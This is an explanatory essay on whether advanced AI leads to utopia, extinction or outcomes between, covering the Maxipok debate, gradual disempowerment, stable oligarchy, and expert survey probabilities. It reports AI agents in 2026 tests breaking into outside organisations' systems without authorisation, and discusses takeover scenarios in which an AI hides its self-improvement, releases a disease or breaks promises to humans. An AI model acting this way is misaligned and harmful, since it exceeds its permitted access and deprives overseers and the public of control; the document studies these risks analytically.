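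| Future | If bliss is 1,000 times better than other uses | If bliss is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss everywhere | 100% | 100% |
| Scholarship and friendship everywhere | 0.1% | 50% |
| Temples everywhere | 0.1% | 50% |
| Half bliss, half temples | 50.05% | 75% |
| Extinction | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, worlds of scholars and worlds of temples are in the low cluster with extinction, although their inhabitants may love their lives. A temple builder could make the same table with temples at the top. More powerful technology would create more kinds of extreme world, but each judge would still put one kind in the high cluster and the rest in the low one. Each side would see the other's complete victory as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

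The rarity of valuable arrangements of matter doesn't establish such a large ratio, because people don't choose arrangements at random, just as aircraft makers don't choose designs at random. The ratio depends on how much value the likely uses of matter produce.

Three facts limit the possible answers, though they don't determine whether the ratio is 10 or 10,000. Resources can produce harm as well as good, which rules out some standard distributions with long upper tails because they have no negative values. Physics limits how much computation a unit of energy can support, so there is probably a maximum amount of value too. And some people will deliberately aim for the best use of resources, while a much smaller number may aim for the worst, so both ends of the range are more likely than a smooth curve would suggest.

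### What intense experiences suggest

If hedonism is true, people's best experiences give some evidence about the ratio. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt around his seizures were worth ten years of life. In a preliminary survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios.

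These reports suggest that a few experiences rank far above the others. But a ratio of about a thousand would take ten doublings in a row, and a single doubling at the top of someone's list is weak evidence that there are nine more above it. People may also remember ecstasy as more intense than it was.

Research on the senses points the other way. Under the Weber-Fechner law, each doubling of a physical stimulus, such as the brightness of a light, adds the same amount to how strong it feels. Some evidence suggests that pleasure behaves similarly, in which case more of a pleasant stimulus soon makes little difference. However, the law might hold within each kind of experience while some kinds are far better than others. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a parent for whom cradling a new baby might be vastly better than any ice cream, although cradling twins would be less than twice as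 good as cradling one.

They also ask readers to choose between two lives. In the first, a person spends ten years feeling as good as in the best moments of their life so far. In the second, the person has three days of the best possible experience and spends the rest of the ten years in a neutral state. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so preferring the first life implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the person's best moments so far. MacAskill and Assadi think the first life is better or that the choice is at least unclear, though they admit that people may fail to imagine what the best experience would be like.

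Human feelings may be a poor guide to what future minds could feel. Evolution made it much easier to cause people terrible pain than intense joy. An injury can end someone's chances of having children within minutes, and nothing good that happens that quickly helps those chances as much. Engineers who designed new kinds of minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance, so those minds might feel joy as intense as our worst misery.

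Other theories of wellbeing make the ratio even harder to estimate. Suppose a new kind of being wants its ideal life a thousand times more than any human wants anything. A preference-satisfactionist would have to decide whether this being gains a thousand times more than a contented human, and there is no agreed way to compare their gains. An objective-list theorist would have to compare the deepest possible appreciation of beauty with ordinary enjoyment of a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic about Extremity of the Best and that it deserves more research.

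### When different groups share the universe

Even if Extremity of the Best is true, different groups may divide the available resources. If people who make valorium hold a share s of the universe, and every other use is a thousandth as good, the future achieves this fraction of its possible value:

s + (1 − s)/1,000

A share of 30% gives just over 30% of possible value, and a share of 60% gives just over 60%. The share can take any value, so the total can fall anywhere between the two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi think people could raise the share slightly by strengthening better moral views before anyone settles space, which would improve the future even if it prevented no catastrophe. Individuals can also split their own budgets between themselves and what they believe is good.

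They also think a division could last. Attackers would have to cross light years of space and hit precise targets. Defenders could surround themselves with protective dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If holding a star system is much easier than capturing one, the first settlers may keep it indefinitely.

*Beyond Maxipok* allows for such intermediate futures but gives them little probability, partly because groups would trade. As in the deal over near and far units, a good bargain can bring the future much closer to everyone's ideal than an even split would. Such a bargain requires groups to want different things, and Extremity of the Best makes hybrid uses unpromising.

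A forum reader offered a different reply, that the differences between groups may average out if a vast number of them share the universe. Suppose each group independently has a 10% chance of making valorium. With ten groups, the share that makes it will typically be within about 9 percentage points of 10%, so futures vary a lot. With 10,000 groups, it will typically be within 0.3 points. Surviving futures then form a narrow cluster, and avoiding extinction seems to be all that matters.

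This works only if the groups' choices are independent, and they probably wouldn't be. All the groups would come from one planet, and many might use similar AI systems or follow the same founding laws. A change to those laws could raise every group's chance from 10% to 11%, which would make every surviving future about a tenth more valuable. The futures would still form a narrow cluster, but people could change its value, which Dichotomy rules out.

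### Uncertainty about which theory is right

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty weakens the case for two clusters. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit, or how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. Someone who takes several theories seriously should average their predictions, and the average may have no clear gap in the middle.

Suppose one theory gives the future a 50% chance of being worth 0 and a 50% chance of being worth 100, while a rival theory makes every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. Someone who gives each theory a 50% chance should put a 40% chance on the future's value being between 10 and 90. Someone who is 95% confident in the first theory should put only a 4% chance on that range. The argument is therefore strong only for people who are seriously unsure which theory is right.

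Averaging can also fail if the theories have different stakes. Suppose the best future is worth 100,000 on a common scale under the first theory, while values under the second still run from 0 to 100. The second theory then barely affects the average, which has a 75% chance of being close to 0 and a 25% chance of being 100,000, so the two clusters remain.

A common scale is hard to find because the two theories are based on different ideas of what value is. MacAskill and Assadi list several possible rules for setting one. One rule fixes the gap in value between the best possible outcome and a worthless one, so that it is the same under every theory. Another instead fixes the value of a small everyday difference, such as whether I stubbed my toe today. With this second rule, if the best future is a million times as important as a stubbed toe under one theory and a billion times as important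 under another, its value is a thousand times higher under the latter.

None of their rules makes the best future better if value has an upper limit than if it has none, so averaging in the view that there is a limit should weaken the clusters. The view that good societies drift towards the best one would raise the stakes only if this drift happens when moral realism is true, and morality has much lower stakes when realism is false. MacAskill and Assadi reject the first condition because people can know what is right and ignore it.

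Extremity of the Best is harder to dismiss, because the stubbed-toe rule does give it higher stakes. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning favours ever more extreme views. If a view on which the best use is 1,000 times better deserves some credence, so do views with ratios of 100,000 and 10 billion. Suppose their probabilities are 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Multiplying each ratio by its probability gives 100, 1,000 and 10 million, so the most extreme view dominates. An even more extreme one would dominate that, and so on, so the average has no finite value, as in the St Petersburg game.

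That is a good reason to distrust the rule, but it doesn't show which rule would be better. Someone who is unsure how to compare theories can't be confident about whether the clusters remain after averaging.

### Whether smaller changes last

Maxipok could still be right if Dichotomy is false, provided that everything except catastrophe eventually stops mattering. Even the effects of wars and dictatorships might fade over millions of years.

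MacAskill and Assadi reply that if only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, people should instead maximise the chance that some civilisation originating with humans survives, including an AI civilisation. This rule would give no reason to work on AI alignment, because such a civilisation would survive even if an AI killed everyone and then spread across the galaxy.

They also think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. A dictator who could hold power securely for only ten years might use that time to find ways of holding it for twenty more, and by then have an AI that could enforce the regime indefinitely. Some social arrangements have lasted a long time without AI. Genetic evidence suggests that many neighbouring Indian communities have rarely intermarried for thousands of years. That is still very short compared with the future of a star system, so the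 case for permanent effects depends mainly on what AI and space settlement make possible.

### What critics reply

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page of his Effective Altruism Forum posts, Owen Cotton-Barratt objects to calling Maxipok false, because Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. He thinks people should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. The world-government example shows that an action can be better than the one Maxipok recommends, but people also need a practical way to find such actions. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi suggest some promising actions but don't show that people who looked for them would do better on average.

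Another forum commenter thinks Maxipok is easier to agree on, because China, Russia and the United States might all promise not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent. That advantage is smaller than it looks, because existential catastrophe includes futures that are ruined without anyone dying, and rival governments disagree about which those are. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, doubts the rule gives much guidance, because people who want to reduce existential risk still don't know whether to slow AI down or to solve alignment quickly, before somebody reckless builds a dangerous system.

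Cotton-Barratt considers the strict version of Dichotomy implausible and suspects that Bostrom wouldn't have accepted it either. He finds a weaker version much more appealing. He suggests that most lock-ins that predictably take us away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. They would therefore already count as existential catastrophes, and people following Maxipok would try to prevent them. He stresses the word "most" and accepts that an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't would be an exception.

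Bostrom's definition requires a "drastic" loss without giving a percentage. If people called every lasting loss drastic, there would be a gap between the clusters by definition. The 10% threshold makes the weaker claim falsifiable, because a lock-in that leaves 50% or 95% of possible value counts against it.

If this is true, Maxipok still works as a rule of thumb. Suppose there are ten equally likely lock-ins, and nine leave 5% of possible value while one leaves 50%. The nine account for 94% of the expected loss, so somebody who prevented only catastrophes would be working on nearly all of the problem. If five left 5% and five left 60%, the same person would be ignoring 30% of the expected loss.

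It supports Dichotomy less, because a threshold of 10% makes the low cluster quite wide. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, and someone finds a way to make it leave 8% of possible value instead of nothing. That raises the expected value of the future by 0.04, as much as the world government lowered it. Under Maxipok, this doesn't count as an improvement, since the catastrophe is as likely as before. The formula doesn't include the gain either, because it assigns every catastrophe a value of zero.

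Cotton-Barratt says he has intuitive sympathy for the weaker claim, but he offers no data. The claim would follow if most lasting mistakes caused losses as large as the 90% losses in the example of ten decisions, or if Extremity of the Best were true and one group controlled nearly everything. Nobody has measured how much value a typical lasting mistake destroys, and MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about Extremity of the Best. Even if the weaker claim is right, it gives no reason to expect extinction, because most of the lock-ins that it classes as catastrophes would leave people or other minds alive.

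## Outcomes between utopia and extinction

A country might adopt AI about as slowly as it adopted electricity. An AI that had seized control might leave the Earth to people and use the rest of the solar system itself. People who expect utopia or extinction rarely deny that such outcomes are possible, but they usually reply that these would turn into one of the extremes.

### An early map

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak (2023) described five possible futures in their essay *Five Worlds of AI*.

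| World | What AI can do | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls, perhaps because costs rise too quickly | Some jobs change, but less than people had hoped or feared |
| Futurama | AI does much expert work cheaply and remains a tool | Poverty falls and health care improves |
| AI-Dystopia | The same as in Futurama | Governments and companies watch everyone, and a tiny elite gets rich |
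| Singularia | AI improves itself without human data or hardware | Kindly AIs give people unlimited abundance |
| Paperclipalypse | The same as in Singularia | AIs kill everyone, probably from indifference |

Three of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds lie between the extremes. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on the same technology, so the difference between them is political. Aaronson and Barak say the same world could look like Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, much as people now disagree about industrial civilisation. They chose extreme cases on purpose and gave no probabilities. One reader said the list lacked a world that changes fast and ends up as a complicated mixture of good and bad.

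The blogger Lovre gives four reasons to expect a mixed outcome in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*. AI may improve gradually, so that weaker systems make the world more resilient before a dangerous one arrives. It may be superhuman at mathematics and science but not at much else. Alignment may be fairly easy, yet people may not use it for anything as ambitious as working out humanity's ideal values. And people may find it easier to trade with AIs than many writers suppose. Lovre therefore expects the future to resemble the present, as a compromise among many parties. The post lists these reasons quickly, without much argument, and mostly covers the arrival of powerful AI, though a compromise reached then could still collapse a century later.

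### How long a middle world has to last

Suppose that in each century a world between utopia and extinction has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent utopia and a 10% chance of ending in extinction. The chance that it is still in between is 11% after 1,000 years and about one in five billion after 10,000 years. If both chances are 1% per century instead, it is 82% after 1,000 years and 13% after 10,000 years.

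The objection that middle worlds are only stages depends on how their chance of ending changes over time. If that chance stays the same, every middle world eventually ends, but if it shrinks fast enough, some may never end. The example also assumes that utopia is permanent. If a utopia can decay into an ordinary world, extinction is the only permanent state, and the same reasoning implies extinction rather than one of two extremes.

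A world that lasted 1,000 years would be the only world that about forty generations knew. Anyone who cares about those people has reason to ask what their lives would be like, whatever came afterwards.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to keep improving but its effects to come slowly, because companies have to turn new abilities into products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems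 caused by the delay are obvious.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients: two years of thinking and eight of trials and approval. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to eight years, and an AI a thousand times cleverer would still need eight. Only the people who run or regulate trials could shorten the trials and approval.

In this world, people and their institutions keep control, and AI remains a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that humans will do many jobs better than the best AIs for at least the next 50 years, and that people will also work on controlling AI systems. Life would probably improve, though unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that rivals may use AI to outdo one another without much benefit to anyone else.

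Slow adoption offers less protection against misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. They want societies to strengthen many separate defences rather than rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they are answering, agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. He could be right on both points, in which case an economy that changed slowly might still suffer a sudden disaster.

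Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that this world is permanent. They say they don't know what comes after it, and that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have tried to predict computers. In November 2025, they and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, things will not be normal at all.

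They disagree about how anyone would get there. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which limits how fast it could develop. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan (2026) repeated this caveat in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, but added that he isn't very worried about it. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that advanced AI would not be slow to spread and that AI progress has no strict speed limits.

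Some of the limits on AI would last much longer than others. A hospital can require a doctor's signature for as long as patients, insurers and courts want one, but an army or an investment fund has rivals who may gain by no longer requiring human approval. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI should stay outside AI systems, and they call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. A normal-technology world would therefore be most secure where people can enforce such limits on every competitor, and least secure in war, finance and AI research.

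### What happened in 2025 and 2026

AI's abilities grew quickly. By METR's estimates, a leading model of early 2025 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A little over a year later, that task length had risen to at least 16 hours. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, in March 2026, the best AI had scored under 1%. In September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 63%.

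These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected them. They had agreed in the joint statement that AI might outscore people on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028, including ARC-AGI-3. They think a high score is weak evidence that AI can replace someone in a real job. They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI much better than professional canvassers at raising real donations, which weakens that prediction but doesn't refute it, because a donation isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

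Adoption by firms was much slower. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, reaching 90% would take another 11 years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from the same month, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

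Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts this pattern, but so does the early part of almost any other account, including *AI 2027*. Both sides signed the joint statement, which says that the world of early 2029 will probably look much like today's. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly, so nobody can simply extrapolate from the early trend. The Census figure also counts a firm that uses AI to write advertisements the same as one that has handed its accounting over to AI.

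Slow adoption across the economy also doesn't slow the companies where self-improvement would begin. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. Independent evidence suggests more modest abilities. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor described this in August 2026 as early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, though two cases from one summer can't establish a lasting limit.

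During 2026, several AI agents also acted without authorisation. In the most serious case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached outside organisations during badly configured tests. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". These incidents make that claim look too confident, but they fall far short of a takeover. People discovered the breaches and shut the agents down, and no agent kept control of anything.

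Both companies then paused some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses are evidence that developers can stop when something alarms them, as some stories of human survival require, but weaker evidence that they would stop for long. The companies set the terms themselves, some of the pauses lasted only weeks, and an AI that hid its behaviour better would have given them less reason to stop.

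### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any single alarming incident. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because they can't run without human work. For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up roughly 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments educate their citizens and listen to them partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

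If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose to firms that didn't. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its voters. The companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying and persuasion, which would make further restrictions on AI harder to pass. Young people who expected AI to take over a profession would stop training for it, so employers would need AI even more. All of this could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

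Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 90 of an economy's 100 units and AI systems direct 10. The human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 15%. After 50 years, people have 395 units, more than four times as much as before, but direct only 3.5% of the total.

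People could lose influence over culture in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. People might enjoy excellent films, AI companions and long lives but have hardly any say in what civilisation as a whole does.

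In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to survive. AI-run industries might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If people's income quadrupled but the price of land rose twentyfold, they could afford only a fifth as much land as before. Entertainment and pleasant drugs might be almost free while food became hard to afford.

The argument is also relevant to the claim that technology makes ideologies more extreme. An ideology that badly harms its followers usually dies out with them, as the celibate Shakers nearly have. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limit disappears if AI systems can hold and spread an ideology themselves. An ideology that no human society could survive might then last indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up the search for ideas that spread well, such as absolutist moral codes.

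Relative disempowerment might last as a comfortable middle outcome if people had a permanent right to 5% of everything the economy produced, because their share would then hold however fast the AI sector grew. But that right would be hard to enforce against a state and companies that no longer needed them. Pensioners today live well without working, but they are protected by their votes, their property and their children in the police and the army. That protection would weaken once machines filled those jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources that a more efficient user would want. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

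*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment could lead to riots, bans or wars that cut off the supply of chips, and any of these might halt the process before people had lost all influence. The interruption might also leave people much poorer, so it could lead to another outcome between utopia and extinction. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this criticism by arguing that AI's economic power would weaken political and cultural resistance. Nobody has measured how strong that effect is.

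A milder version could happen without a great advance in AI. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, dismisses both utopia and a merger of humans with machines as unlikely. It warns of a drift into automated institutions that don't care about anyone, and cites customer-service systems that allow no exceptions and rarely connect a caller with a person who can help. These systems annoy people, but people can still complain, vote and sometimes switch to another company. The example shows how an institution can stop responding to individuals, but not how everyone would lose the power to change it.

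Present labour markets are weak evidence about whether AI will be a normal technology or lead to gradual disempowerment, because wages would also be good in the early years of disempowerment. Thompson pointed out in 2026 that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse shortly before it is complete.

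### A takeover that leaves people alive

An AI might also take control quickly and then let people live. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Sparing people would therefore be worthwhile for an AI that cared about them even slightly. If it valued human survival at a millionth of everything else it could achieve, and keeping people alive took a billionth of its resources, it would value their survival a thousand times more than what it gave up.

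Yudkowsky objected in a 2024 essay that an AI wouldn't spare humanity merely because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. The Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77. A billionaire won't give a stranger $77 just because it is such a small part of his wealth. This is a good answer to anyone who argues only that the AI would give up very little, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who thinks the AI might care about humans a little. Rich people do pay for many small things they care about slightly, such as the survival of a rare bird.

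The dispute is over whether an AI would care about people at all. In a comment on *Five Worlds of AI*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with thousands of small desires. Nine-tenths are easily satisfied, the rest would use up all the nearby galaxies, and none of the thousands is a desire for people to live happily. Another reader asked why an AI would have desires that large, since humans got their urge to expand from natural selection and companies don't train AI that way. Barak replied that people have learned to protect other species and that an AI would have good reason to do the same. He argued that even a very clever AI could not foresee the distant future, so it would be rash to destroy a form of life that might prove useful. He compared such an AI to Harvard, which manages its endowment carefully because it plans to survive for centuries.

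Barak's kind of caution would save some humans, but not necessarily many. An AI that wanted to preserve our species as a precaution could keep a few thousand people in a reserve, or perhaps just frozen embryos. An AI that cared a little about the wishes of the people already alive would have to do much more, although this would take only a billionth of its vast resources.

Christiano and the researchers Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt have also argued that trade could protect people. Before an AI had taken control, people could still hinder it, so it might promise to leave them the Earth in return for their cooperation. It might also treat people well in case it one day met a stronger power, perhaps another AI, that would reward it for doing so. The AI's promise would protect people only if it had reason to keep it, a problem that any weak party has with a strong one. Lovre suggests that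 people could improve their chances by treating AI systems well now, to show that they are willing to cooperate.

Sparing people might take an AI little effort in the long run but hinder it at first. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) separates deaths in the struggle for control from deaths in the industrial expansion afterwards. An AI that was unsure of winning might release a disease to improve its chances, even if it would have spared everyone once its control was secure. Factories that covered the land and heated the oceans could kill most people unless the AI slowed the expansion to protect them. A takeover could therefore kill billions of people without causing extinction.

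AI's dependence on people may give them some protection. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in an essay for the magazine Noema, note that people mine the metals, run the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables that AI needs. They think a superintelligence would see this and try to preserve humanity, because it would need people much as people need the plants that make oxygen. They accept that it might decide otherwise if all this production, including the logistics, became fully automatic. Their argument therefore applies only until then, though they expect that to take a long time because robotics develops slowly. Even before then, it protects only the people whose work AI needs, such as miners.

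If an AI did decide to let people live, the arrangement could outlast most human ones. It would last as long as the AI's goals did, which may be a very long time, and it wouldn't depend on a balance of power or on successors honouring an old agreement. People might have good lives on Earth under such an AI, or lives like those of the conserved pandas. Someone who wanted to fill galaxies with happy people would consider either outcome close to worthless, but a community that wanted only its valley might consider the first excellent.

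### Stable rule by a few people

People could also stay in charge of AI while a small group took power from nearly everyone else. Examples include AI-Dystopia and the *AI 2027* ending in which a small committee controls the AI. If machines replaced soldiers and officials, the rulers would hardly need the public.

How people lived would depend on what the rulers wanted, which most people would have no way to influence. Generous rulers of an enormously rich economy could give everyone a good house and excellent medical care at little cost to themselves, and still forbid them to organise, publish or leave. Fanatical rulers could force the same population to follow their doctrine in every detail of life.

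In the past, some dictatorships loosened their control because they needed capable citizens. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, which invested in education while they were autocracies and became democracies about two generations later. A government whose machines did the skilled work would have less reason to educate people, so dictatorships could stop loosening in this way.

The rulers might still quarrel. In 43 BCE Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus agreed to share power over Rome. Octavian pushed Lepidus aside seven years later, and in 31 BCE he defeated Antony and ruled alone. Venice's noble families shared power for much longer. From 1297 they largely closed the city's governing council to newcomers, and complicated rules stopped any one family from taking over. They held power until an army under Napoleon ended their rule in 1797.

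Rule by a few can therefore last for centuries without AI, if the rulers restrain one another and no outsider is strong enough to remove them. AI might help with both conditions. It could enforce the rules among the rulers, and a regime that covered the whole world would have no outside power to fear. But each ruler would also have a reason to corrupt the shared AI before the others did, and any ruler who succeeded would become a dictator. Dictatorship is also an outcome between utopia and extinction, and the change would not necessarily bring either one closer. The clearest way such a regime could lead to extinction is if the rulers depended on the AI for everything and had misjudged its goals.

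### A divided world of many AIs and states

Power might instead stay divided among several states, many companies and perhaps AI systems that own property. This could happen if nobody's lead in AI lasted long enough to be decisive. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the main techniques for building AI are widely known, that there is no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that rivals can match the most advanced systems within months.

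Lives would vary greatly from place to place. One state might share its wealth and protect free speech, its neighbour might watch every citizen, and a third might hand its government to an AI. People might or might not be free to move between them. People with almost any set of values would probably find some things in such a world admirable and others appalling.

A balance of power could sustain an outcome between utopia and extinction. Suppose three powers have strengths of 40, 35 and 25. If the strongest attacks one of the others, the two weaker ones can combine their 60 against its 40. If the leader grows by 20% a year and the others by 15%, the leader becomes stronger than both together in a little under ten years, and the balance ends. If the others can copy its advances within months, it never outgrows them for that long. An AI that improved itself in secret would be the most serious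 threat to the balance, because its rivals would have nothing to copy. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group all want governments to watch for such secret advances, because they think secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination.

Balances of power can also fail through war. The European balance lasted for centuries, but the powers fought repeatedly and sometimes divided up a weaker neighbour. The nuclear powers have avoided an all-out war since 1945, partly because each expects to lose far more than it could win. Weapons that acted within seconds, or that made a first strike look safe, would weaken that restraint. Cheap defences would strengthen it, as would the distances between star systems if settlers ever claimed different ones.

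Competition could also end human control of such a world without a war. Kulveit and colleagues fear that each state would let AI make more of its decisions because its rivals did, until people controlled none of the states. A treaty could prevent this if every state could check that the others complied. Large data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, are easier to check than changes to the software they run.

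## What experts' probabilities show

A middle world can be possible without being likely. Nobody can measure how likely it is, so the closest thing to evidence is the probabilities that AI researchers and experienced forecasters give. Many surveys cover only disaster. The few that cover the whole range of outcomes are the most useful for judging the utopia-or-extinction claim.

### From extremely good to extremely bad

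AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey was the largest. Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

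The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. The mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. About 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least a 25% chance. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, gives median probabilities of 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 80% because the median respondent may differ from one category to another. The three middle categories account for 55 of the 80 points.

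In 2023 each respondent also answered one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance. News reports often quote a range of 38% to 51% because they include the question on which 38% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance.

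AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the team invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. On the first question in the table, the mean answer rose from 16.2% to 18.3% and the median from 5% to 10%.

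Opinion changed less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half say 10% or more. In the fourth survey, 51% did so across the three questions. The answers were also 21 months old when published, and respondents gave them well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Divided experts and divided outcomes

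An average of experts' probabilities can't show whether the experts are divided between optimists and pessimists or whether each of them thinks extreme outcomes are likely. Two imaginary panels of 100 people illustrate this.

| Respondents | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, each of 50 optimists | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
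| Panel A, each of 50 pessimists | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Panel A, average** | **50%** | **0%** | **0%** | **0%** | **50%** |
| Panel B, each of 100 members | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Panel B, average** | **50%** | **0%** | **0%** | **0%** | **50%** |

Everyone in Panel A is certain which extreme will happen, and half of them are wrong. The members of Panel B all agree that they don't know which extreme to expect. They would gladly pay for research into what decides the outcome, while Panel A's members think they already know.

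Experts can also be divided without expecting anything extreme. If half a panel were certain that the outcome would be "on balance good" and the other half were certain that it would be "on balance bad", all of them would reject the utopia-or-extinction claim.

In 2023, about 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, so the individual answers don't look like Panel A. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave "extremely good" at least 5%. In a summary of the results, AI Impacts wrote that there are few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI.

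These answers don't look like Panel B either. A person who gives 1% to each extreme and 98% to the middle is among the 64%, but doesn't expect utopia or extinction.

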